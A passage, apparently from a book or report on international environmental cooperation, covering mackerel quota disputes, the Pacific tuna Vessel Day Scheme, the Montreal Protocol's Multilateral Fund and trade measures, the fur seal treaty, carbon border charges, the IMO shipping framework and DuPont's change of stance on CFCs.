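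The six coastal parties have sometimes agreed on a total catch without agreeing on how to divide it. In October 2024 they settled on 576,958 tonnes for 2025 and left the shares for later, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. Each then set its own quota. The fleets seem to have caught roughly 800,000 tonnes in 2025, about 40 per cent more than the agreed total.

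The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, recommended an Atlantic mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026. In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes without the EU, Greenland or Russia. The European Commission objected that it had not been consulted and that the limit was 72 per cent above the scientific advice, as The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* reported.

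| Mackerel in 2026 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Scientific advice | 174,357 |
| Limit agreed by the four | 299,010 |
| Shares the four gave themselves (79.45%) | 237,563 |
| Remainder for the EU, Greenland and Russia | 61,447 |
| Russia's own quota | 67,548 |
| Expected catch | about 400,000 |

The four parties' shares added up to more than the total catch scientists had advised for all fleets. Russia's quota, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), was larger than the total the four had left for everyone else. In August 2026 the regional fisheries commission capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling boats that exceeded it.

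Even so, the deal probably reduced fishing. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) estimated that the deal would hold the coastal states' catch to about 107.5 per cent of the limit, compared with almost 118 per cent without it. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, put the expected catch at about half that of 2025.

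The parties also used quota as payment in these talks. Transfers from the other three raised Britain's share from 25.36 to 30.55 per cent, according to the Scottish Government's record of the agreement. The transfers came to about 15,500 tonnes and accompanied deals on access to one another's waters. The arrangement runs through 2028 and then continues unless a party gives a year's notice or all four agree on something else.

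ICES doubled its recommended mackerel catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes. A Scottish industry leader said the improving stock vindicated the 2026 limit (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). The evidence for that is weak. Havforskningsinstituttet attributed the improvement partly to the cut in fishing and partly to two-year-old fish joining the breeding stock, and those fish hatched before anyone had agreed on the limit. The stock is only just above the level at which its ability to reproduce suffers. Even if the fleets follow the new advice, there is a 33 per cent chance that the stock will fall below that level in 2028.

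Talks among all six parties in March 2026 made no progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026). Each party has a good reason to hold out. A permanent extra percentage point of a 350,000-tonne limit is worth 3,500 tonnes every year, while the damage from one more season without a deal falls on everyone. The Faroe Islands, for example, would bear the whole loss from cutting their own quota but receive only about an eighth of the later gain in catches.

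### Selling days at sea

Eight Pacific island states, including Papua New Guinea, Kiribati and Tuvalu, control waters that supply a large part of the world's skipjack, the tuna usually sold in cans. They are known as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement. Most of the large boats that fish there come from Asia and the United States. Until the 2000s each government negotiated its own licence fees, so fleets could play one government off against another.

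The Vessel Day Scheme, which began in 2007, replaced these licences with a limited number of fishing days. The governments set a yearly total, which in recent years has been around 45,000 days for purse seiners. These boats encircle schools of fish with a net. The governments divide the days among themselves by a formula based on past fishing in each country's waters and on where the fish are. Each government then sells its days to foreign or domestic fleets, or transfers them to another member. A boat longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days for every day it fishes, and one shorter than 50 metres uses half a day.

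The governments also agreed on a minimum price per fishing day, which rose from $5,000 in 2012 to $8,000 in 2015. Their combined income from the fishery rose from about $60 million in 2010 to nearly $500 million a year by the end of the decade. Higher tuna prices explain some of the increase, but fleets would hardly have paid so much for fishing days if they could have got them elsewhere. In good years, fishing fees supply most of the Kiribati government's revenue.

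The scheme works much like a cartel. If a boat catches 30 tonnes of fish in a day and sells them for $1,500 a tonne, it earns $45,000, so it can pay $10,000 for the right to fish that day and still cover its fuel and crew. But a government that secretly sold a thousand extra days would earn another $10 million, while the other seven suffered most of the damage to the price and the stock. Satellite tracking and onboard observers make such sales hard to hide.

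The catch can still grow under a limit on fishing days. If better sonar and fish-finding buoys raise the catch per day by 2 per cent a year, the same number of days yields 22 per cent more fish after a decade. The members therefore have to cut the number of days from time to time to keep the pressure on the stock constant.

The island states earn money from restraint almost at once, because limiting fishing days raises the price of each day before the fish stock changes. Mackerel fleets get nothing comparable for fishing less. The island governments could arrange such payments because skipjack fleets had few other places to catch as much, and because they had few boat owners of their own to protect.

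### Later deadlines

A country that makes most of its own refrigerators cannot sell access to them in this way. The Montreal Protocol instead let developing countries delay the CFC controls by ten years if their annual consumption stayed below the Article 5 limit of 0.3 kilograms per person.

That allowance was generous. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them in 1987, so they could in principle have used 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world production at the time. The later schedule for developing countries froze CFC consumption in 1999 and ended it in 2010, 14 years after developed countries had stopped.

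Delay reduces the cost of conversion in two ways. Suppose converting a country's factories would cost $100 million today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, paying the same bill in ten years would cost $61 million in today's terms. If substitutes also became 30 per cent cheaper by then, the cost would fall to $43 million. But industry may keep building the old kind of factory. If capacity grew by 7 per cent a year, it would nearly double in ten years, and conversion would then cost about $85 million in today's terms. Most of the saving would be lost, and ten more years of emissions would have damaged the ozone layer.

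The Kigali Amendment gave India, the Gulf states and a few others a later schedule than other developing countries because some substitutes were still unproven in their very hot summers and their demand for air conditioning was growing rapidly. A separate exemption covers certain equipment in 34 hot countries. Developing countries must stop using HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, by 2030. But until 2040 they may use an average of 2.5 per cent of their former level each year to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

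Countries measure their HFC cuts from a baseline, and the way they calculate it affects what they do before the cuts begin. For most developing countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of an earlier baseline for HCFCs. Each extra tonne consumed in those years therefore raised a country's later allowance. Chinese manufacturers competed for shares of the future national quota by producing more and selling below cost. In some other countries, the COVID-19 pandemic depressed imports during the baseline years, and in 2023 the parties had to take a separate decision on those countries' baselines.

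### The fur seal treaty

Payments can help where extra time is not enough. The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 was one of the earliest environmental treaties to use them. Its parties were the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada. Fur seals breed on a few islands, most of which then belonged to the United States and Russia, and spend the rest of the year at sea. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them there, outside anyone's jurisdiction.

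Hunting at sea was wasteful. Many seals sank before the crew could reach them, and many others were mothers whose pups then starved on land. On the islands, hunters could pick out young males, most of which a herd can spare because a few males mate with many females. By 1911 the largest herd, on Alaska's Pribilof Islands, had fallen from around two million to well under 250,000.

The four governments banned hunting at sea and shared the skins taken on land. The United States and Russia each gave 15 per cent of their skins to Canada and 15 per cent to Japan. Japan, which had a small breeding island, gave 10 per cent of its skins to each of the others. If the United States took 50,000 skins in a year, Canada and Japan each received 7,500 without sending out any boats.

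Canada and Japan had to stop hunting seals at sea at once, but the herd would take years to recover. The United States therefore paid each of them a $200,000 advance against later deliveries of skins. Fishing crews who have to stay in port while a stock recovers need a similar advance but seldom get one.

Several features kept the treaty going for three decades. Killing on land did so much less damage that every party could earn more than before. The payment was a share of the harvest, so it grew with the herd, and a country that resumed hunting at sea would have reduced its own income. There were only four parties, and none needed to inspect distant factories to check the others' compliance. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett also stresses that members refused to import skins taken at sea, which discouraged newcomers.

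The Pribilof herd recovered to more than a million animals. Japan withdrew in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish. The same countries revived the arrangement in 1957, with Canada and the Soviet Union as parties in their own right, and it lasted until 1984. By then many Americans objected to killing seals at all, and the US Senate did not approve another extension.

### How the Multilateral Fund costs a project

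Phasing out CFCs produced no revenue to share, so governments had to provide the money. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the costs of complying beyond what a firm would have spent anyway. Developed countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which mainly reflects national income. An executive committee of seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries approves the projects. If the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of each group.

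An invented refrigerator factory that uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year shows how the costing works.

| Item | $ thousand |
|---|---|
| New equipment, safety work and training | 1,300 |
| Less improvements the firm would have paid for anyway | −200 |
| Extra cost of substitute chemicals for a limited period | +150 |
| Incremental cost | 1,250 |
| Less 20 per cent, because foreigners own a fifth of the firm | −250 |
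| Grant | 1,000 |

The grant comes to $10 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use that it eliminates. For household refrigerators, the Fund set a ceiling of $13.76 a kilogram, so this project would qualify. If converting the factory cost more than the ceiling, the owner would have to pay the difference.

Paying firms to close or convert dirty factories could encourage them to build more. The Fund therefore does not pay to close or convert CFC capacity installed after July 1995 or HCFC capacity installed after September 2007. Firms must also destroy or disable their old equipment, so that they cannot sell it to competitors.

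The costing method suits large factories better than small countries. A course for refrigeration technicians costs about as much in a country that uses 10 tonnes of refrigerant a year as in one that uses 100, so the cost per kilogram is about ten times higher in the smaller market. Cuba made this argument for small consumers in July 2026, and Samoa and the Cook Islands described similar difficulties in the Pacific.

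By the early 2020s the Fund had approved more than $4 billion for projects in over 140 countries. These projects eliminated close to 500,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, at roughly $8 a kilogram. The total counts some chemicals twice, once when a factory stops making them and once when another stops using them. Some firms would also have switched without help as substitutes became cheaper. But the EPA estimated that the Protocol's benefits far exceeded its costs, so the Fund would still seem well worth the money if it had caused only half the reduction.

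### The 2026 funding round

For 2024–2026 the parties gave the Fund a record $965 million. Their technical advisers first estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion, then revised the range to $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, which is just over half of the low end of the revised range, and less than a third of it without the carryover of unspent money.

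Donors had been complaining about the size of the last funding round for a year. In November 2025 the United States repeatedly said that the round had been too large and that the executive committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by EIA, the campaign group that traced the illegal CFC-11. Australia made the same complaint in July 2026, and New Zealand blamed overestimates for the large carryover.

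Their main technical objection was that the advisers had calculated the cost of cuts from countries' baselines instead of their actual consumption. Suppose a country has a baseline of 100 tonnes, a limit of 90 and actual consumption of 80. It already complies, but the advisers' method would count 10 tonnes of cuts that someone must pay for. The advisers had also assumed that all 19 developing countries outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it, which they admitted was optimistic.

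China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the Fund to match the advisers' estimate. Developing countries face more work in the next few years, as they finish phasing out HCFCs and the second group's HFC limits begin. A country that uses 80 tonnes today may want 110 by then if more of its people buy air conditioners, so it may have to give up more than its present consumption suggests.

The carryover may exist because countries need less money, or because small ministries take years to prepare plans and get them approved, so it does not settle the argument. Donors seem to be right that the estimate was too high for the cuts strictly required by 2029, but it is less clear that it was too high by half.

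China's Article 5 status has made donors more reluctant. The test for that status has no rule for removing it once a country becomes rich. China has received more from the Fund than any other country, while the United States has contributed more than $1 billion. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it declared that China is not a developing country and told the administration to seek China's removal from the list. The United States proposed this, but the other parties did not agree.

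Removing China's Article 5 status would end its funding and bring forward its deadlines for cutting HFCs by about nine years. Supporters argue that the world's second-largest economy can pay for its own factories. China replies that it joined the treaty on these terms and that its income per person is still well below that of the donors. One possible compromise is to follow the example of South Korea and Singapore, which kept their Article 5 status but agreed not to ask for money.

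Donors also have a practical reason to keep paying. China is the largest producer of these chemicals, so its compliance matters most. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end all its production of HCFCs for uses that release them. A government that has already built the factories has a strong bargaining position with donors who want them closed.

### When payment rewards pollution

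The Multilateral Fund covers costs, whereas a carbon market pays a price for each tonne of emissions avoided, however little the reduction cost. In the 2000s, this produced a perverse result with HFC-23.

The Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let factories in developing countries earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Companies in rich countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. One of the gases was HFC-23, a by-product of making the common refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of it was then counted as warming the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

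A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 as a by-product (3 per cent), earned about 3.5 million credits for destroying the HFC-23. At €10 each, the credits were worth €35 million, probably more than twice as much as the HCFC-22. Burning the HFC-23 cost well under €1 per credit. Michael Wara estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that credits for HFC-23 would cost buyers €4.7 billion, while paying factories directly to install and run the equipment would have cost less than €100 million.

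The same factory could have adjusted its process to produce only 1.5 per cent by-product, but that would have halved its income from credits. To prevent abuse, the rules excluded new factories and capped the amount of by-product eligible for credits. These limits helped, but some factories still produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it than when they could not. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that factories in Russia, which used a related scheme with weaker safeguards, raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could sell such credits.

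In 2013, the European Union stopped accepting credits for destroying HFC-23. Before the ban took effect, an official at a Chinese state fund warned that factories might release the gas if nobody paid them to burn it. The Kigali Amendment now requires its parties to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, but atmospheric measurements still indicate higher emissions than governments report.

Paying factories only for agreed costs would have avoided most of this problem, because they would have earned nothing from producing additional waste. But officials would have had to examine each factory's accounts and know what the equipment should cost. A carbon market requires less of this knowledge, which was one of its attractions. It can also find cheap reductions that officials would overlook, so it is a reasonable tool where firms cannot easily create more of what they are paid to destroy.

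### Payment in nuclear and chemical technology

Weapons treaties more often compensate members with goods and services than with money. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to help others develop it if they can. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programme supports cancer treatment and pest control as well as reactors, and governments sell one another power stations, fuel and training.

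Unlike a new foam machine, which does not help a refrigerator factory go back to CFCs, a research reactor can help a country build a nuclear bomb. For its 1974 nuclear test, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and for which the United States had supplied heavy water.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received more assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. Assistance trained scientists and lowered the cost of a bomb, so leaders who later felt threatened had more reason to try for one. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle through the Agency's own programme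 were also more likely to pursue weapons.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that assistance secures restraint, but they do not prove that it causes proliferation. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first, so its ambition may explain why it received assistance. Both studies adjust for threats and wealth, but not for secret intentions, which no dataset records. Weapons programmes are also rare, so a few countries can strongly affect the results.

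Nicholas Miller argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such a programme gives a country greater technical ability, but it also attracts attention and makes the country depend on foreign suppliers. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for weapons. It gave up the purchase after the United States threatened, among other things, to withhold support for its power reactors.

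South Korea's restraint came from the threat to end assistance, so it depended on a supplier willing to carry out that threat. The recipient also has to value the assistance more than the weapons. South Korea needed electricity and American protection, but a government that expects an invasion may care much less about electricity.

Some kinds of nuclear assistance could help a weapons programme more than others. Radiotherapy machines contribute almost nothing, while enrichment and reprocessing plants can make bomb material directly. Governments that want to reward restraint can offer the safer kinds. Proposals to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits on it involve a similar choice. But recipients may value the riskier technology more because it gives them greater independence.

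Suppliers have also weakened the bargain by helping countries that never joined. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. India accepted safeguards on some of its reactors, but it got a benefit that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. The OPCW trains chemists and supports laboratories in developing countries, but this help is probably too small to have persuaded many governments to join. Unhindered trade would be a more valuable benefit, but the parties disagree about it. Since 1985 the Australia Group of exporting countries has coordinated export licensing for chemicals and equipment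 that could help make weapons. Iran and other developing countries argue that these controls should not apply to members in good standing. The exporters reply that the Convention also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons.

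## Trade measures against outsiders

Payments like those from the Multilateral Fund lower the cost of joining an agreement, while trade measures raise the cost of staying out by limiting trade with states that have not joined or do not comply. Treaties commonly call on members to encourage outsiders to join, and some also restrict trade with outsiders that do not follow the rules, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023).

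### The tipping point

In the 100-country example, a country that restrains itself loses c and gains 1 from its own restraint. When c is 3.5, joining therefore leaves it 2.5 worse off. If members also limit trade with outsiders, and each member's limits make an outsider lose 0.1, then an outsider facing ten members loses only 1 by staying out, so it stays out. With 25 members the two losses are equal, and with more than 25 the outsider does better to join. Each new member then increases the loss for those still outside, until all 100 have joined. No country then gains by leaving, because it would save 2.5 and lose 9.9.

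Below 25 members, the group shrinks instead. A group of 15 falls back to the four that would have cooperated without any trade limits. A government's best choice therefore depends on how many others it expects to join.

A treaty can get past the tipping point with a clause that delays it until enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until it had 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Paying early joiners can also work. If countries join one at a time, going from four members to 25 takes 21 payments, which start at 2.1, fall to 0.1 and total about 23. Full restraint is worth 9,650 a year to the 100 countries together, and once it is in place, no country needs a payment to stay.

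The same trade limits are never enough when c is 59.5. Joining then leaves a country 58.5 worse off, while the limits cost an outsider only 9.9 even with 99 members. Each member's limits would have to cost an outsider about 0.6 rather than 0.1. The penalty must therefore rise with the growth a country gives up by joining. A restriction that slows growth costs more every year, so a fixed penalty that is large enough at first soon becomes too small.

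Trade limits also cost the members that impose them. If each member loses as much as the outsider does, the tipping point rises from 25 members to 62, because an early joiner gives up trade with everyone still outside.

### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes the limits that the Protocol's members placed on trade with non-members.

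| Goods | Rule for trade with non-members |
|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | Imports banned from 1990, exports from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers | Imports banned by 1993 |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | Parties to consider a ban; idea dropped in 1993 |
| Technology for making or using them | Exports discouraged, with no new subsidies or export credits for production technology |

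Exporters also had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If its firms sold 1,000 tonnes to a non-member, they used up 1,000 tonnes of their own country's allowance.

South Korea is the clearest case of a country responding to the threat. Its factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself before long. Early estimates put the cost of conversion far above what the Multilateral Fund was expected to pay. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the industry used CFCs to clean circuit boards. It joined the protocol in February 1992, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the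 Protection of the Ozone Layer*.

Members could not have carried out the threat to electronics. In 1993 their technical advisers reported that CFC solvents leave no detectable trace in the finished goods, and members gave up the idea. South Korea had to decide whether to join before it knew this. It also had other reasons to join, including longer deadlines and signs that large multinational companies were abandoning CFCs.

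The threat was not enough for India and China, which could have made CFCs for their own huge markets. Self-sufficiency weakens any trade measure, including controls on exports of advanced chips. India and China said they would join only if they received money, and very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Fund. The OECD concluded that the Fund brought in enough large countries to make staying out expensive for the rest, much as payments do in the example.

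The dates when countries joined don't show whether the trade bans or the Fund influenced them more. Of the 30 countries from Papua New Guinea to Spain in LegaCarta's alphabetical list, 13 joined between July 1992 and July 1993. In those months, the bans on exports to outsiders and on imports of their refrigerators took effect, and the parties made the Fund permanent. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the Protocol's later amendments. This is consistent with countries joining sooner when they have more trade to lose, but the reason may instead be that governments that favour open trade also favour international agreements.

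The bans' second purpose was to stop firms from moving CFC production to a non-member country and exporting from there. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more. The OECD found very few documented cases of such relocation. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, were still non-members, so firms had few places left to move production.

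A country that has not ratified an amendment to the Protocol is an outsider to that amendment. From 2033, the Kigali Amendment bans its parties from trading HFCs with outsiders. The 22 countries that have not yet ratified it will then be able to trade these gases only with one another, unless they ratify it by then or show that they comply anyway.

### Why trade law did not stand in the way

World trade rules generally forbid import bans and do not allow a country to treat one member's goods worse than another's. They make exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve exhaustible natural resources, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism.

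No country ever brought a trade dispute over Article 4, so no panel ruled on it. The OECD lists several features that would have helped defend it. The parties relied on international scientific assessments and restricted the same chemicals at home. They also exempted non-members that followed the rules and submitted data to prove it, so the discrimination depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

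A ban on goods made with CFCs would have been harder to defend under trade law, because a circuit board cleaned with CFCs is the same product as one cleaned with water. But in 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles, so trade law does not rule out all bans based on how goods are produced.

### Chemicals, tuna and banks

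The Chemical Weapons Convention has forbidden its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since April 2000. Members may sell non-members Schedule 3 chemicals, such as the triethanolamine used in cosmetics and cement, if the buyer's government certifies that nobody will use them for weapons.

The prospect of these bans probably helped persuade the United States to join. American chemical manufacturers warned in 1997 that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, about 1 per cent of their total, and the Senate approved the Convention five days before it took effect. The figure came from an industry that wanted ratification, and the Clinton administration was also lobbying hard for it. The bans have not persuaded Egypt or Israel to join. Losing foreign suppliers of thiodiglycol does them little harm, and their reasons for staying out concern their enemies.

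Import bans had quicker results in the Atlantic tuna fishery. In the early 1990s the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) began requiring each shipment of bluefin to carry papers stating where the fish came from and which flag the boat flew. Japan bought much of the catch, and its import records showed large landings by boats registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama, three countries outside ICCAT. In 1996 the commission told its members to stop buying bluefin from all three. Panama joined in 1998 and Honduras in 2001, and ICCAT later lifted both bans.

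A boat owner can register under a new flag within days, however, so a ban on one country's fish may only move boats to another country's flag. Later measures therefore target individual boats. Regional commissions publish lists of vessels caught fishing illegally, and an FAO agreement in force since 2016 requires its parties to keep such vessels out of their ports or deny them fuel and other services. Since 2010 the EU has also required a catch certificate for most imported wild fish, and it can ban fish imports from countries that fail to control their fleets.

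The Basel Committee cannot order trade measures, but its leading members control access to the financial markets of New York and London. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common capital standard and raised the possibility of applying it to foreign banks in their markets. Japan and the other members accepted a joint standard within a year. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the United States used its market power to shift part of the cost of regulation onto Japanese competitors.

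Countries with no seat on the Committee face similar pressure. Since 1991, American law has generally required a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States to show that its home authorities supervise it comprehensively. When an EU bank lends to a bank in a country without equivalent regulation, it must treat the borrower as an ordinary company. This can raise the loan's risk weight from 40 to 100 per cent, so that a $100 million loan requires $8 million of capital instead of $3.2 million. The borrower will probably pay more for the loan as a result.

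Countries give up very little by imposing these limits, because their supervisors want foreign banks to be sound in any case. It is hard to say how much the limits helped spread the Basel standards, since investors and the International Monetary Fund also favour the standards.

### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using tariffs to recruit members for a climate agreement. Each member of the club would keep its carbon price above an agreed minimum, and all would charge the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product, which would be complicated to calculate and would affect only a small part of an outsider's trade.

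Nordhaus simulated whether 15 countries and regions would join a climate club. Without a tariff on non-members, the club collapsed. With a minimum carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, because cutting emissions would have cost some of them more than the tariff.

Small tariffs benefit large importers in this model, since foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business. Members would therefore be willing to impose them, but some might do so partly for the revenue, with little concern for the climate. The proposal would require changes to trade law, and the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate.

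The EU's carbon border charge is narrower, covering only imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. It starts in 2026 and phases in fully by 2034. If making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the EU's carbon price is €80, the importer will eventually owe €160. The EU deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

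Some governments seem to have responded to that incentive. In 2025 Türkiye passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. Both had been working on carbon markets for years, so the border charge may have affected the timing more than the decision. The charge also does little to encourage emissions cuts across a whole industry, because a steelmaker can send the output of its cleanest plant to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

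Other governments have resisted the EU's charge. Russia brought a complaint against it to the World Trade Organization in May 2025. That August, the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying it.

### When the threat comes from outside: shipping

A large economy can also use trade threats to stop a regime from forming. Shipping causes about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework". The framework would limit greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy that ships use, charge ships that exceed the limits, and spend the money on cleaner shipping and on help for developing countries.

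The United States could not have avoided these costs by staying out, because countries enforce IMO rules on every ship that enters their ports, whatever its flag. An American exporter to Rotterdam would still have paid. The US government therefore tried to prevent the framework's adoption and threatened its supporters with tariffs, port charges, visa restrictions and sanctions.

In October 2025 the IMO's members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision on the Net-Zero Framework for a year (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). In April, 63 states had supported the draft. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* attributes the reversal to the tariff threats. The threats probably mattered a good deal, but Saudi Arabia and Russia had their own reasons to oppose a charge on fuel emissions, and some supporters may have preferred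 a delay to losing the vote.

A threat of this kind can deter countries from joining with a smaller penalty while a regime has few members. Suppose that in the 100-country example, with c at 3.5, one large country stays out and threatens to penalize anyone who joins. If 98 others have joined, a country loses 9.8 by staying out and 2.5 by joining, so the penalty must exceed 7.3 to keep it out. If only 40 have joined, a penalty above 1.5 is enough.

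The IMO's voting rules also allow a government to concentrate its threats on a few states. States that together register more than half of the world's shipping tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over 40% between them, and all three are small economies that earn registration fees.

The framework seemed to recover during 2026. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that it survived largely intact through a round of talks that ended in September. But in November the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, said it would never be enforced and put its cost at between $53 billion and $265 billion a year, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). Even the higher figure, from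 the framework's leading opponent, is only about 0.2 per cent of world output.

When the members met again from 30 November to 4 December, DiBella warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). Most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still supported the framework, but the IMO did not put it to a vote. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision would complicate later work on guidelines and verification, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

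The members settled on a three-page outline for a new text. It replaces the two levels of emission limits with a single level at first and leaves the targets open. Companies that miss their targets could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could profit from exceeding the limits, because these investments might earn them a return.

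Negotiations resume in April 2027, and ships would not have to comply before 2030. Tuvalu has said it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The EU needs a global agreement less, because since 2024 it has charged ships that call at its ports for their emissions through its own carbon market. On voyages between the EU and elsewhere, ships pay for half their emissions.

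## Firms and substitute products

Firms that sell a restricted good usually oppose the restriction, and their governments listen to them. But some firms change sides, and a treaty is much easier to ratify when the industry it regulates supports it.

A firm has most reason to switch to a substitute if it can sell the substitute at a higher price. Suppose a company sells 100,000 tonnes of a refrigerant a year at $1 a kilogram and earns 3 cents a kilogram, or $3 million. It could make a safer substitute that sells for $6 a kilogram and earns 60 cents, but nobody will pay $6 while the old product costs $1. If a treaty bans the old product and half the customers buy the substitute, the company earns $30 million a year. The extra $27 million a year would repay a $150 million factory in less than six years.

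A company that can make a substitute refrigerant wants rules that bind its competitors too, because under a ban in only one country, foreign factories could keep selling the old refrigerant elsewhere. A small producer that cannot make the substitute will lose its business, so it has a strong reason to resist. Firms may also accept a treaty because they expect a harsher national law without one, or because the public blames them for the damage.

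### DuPont and CFCs

The American company DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont helped pay for research and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it argued against any restriction, saying that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

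Many companies stopped using CFCs in spray cans without waiting for firm evidence of harm. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would do so, other companies followed, and the US government then banned most aerosol uses. European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. The American producers were left with more factories than they needed, and for more than a decade their prices rose no faster than inflation.

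In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise producers and users against the plan through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. New scientific reports then lowered the forecast of ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in wider rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete.

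British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. That September DuPont publicly backed international limits. It later supported the Montreal Protocol, although it would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

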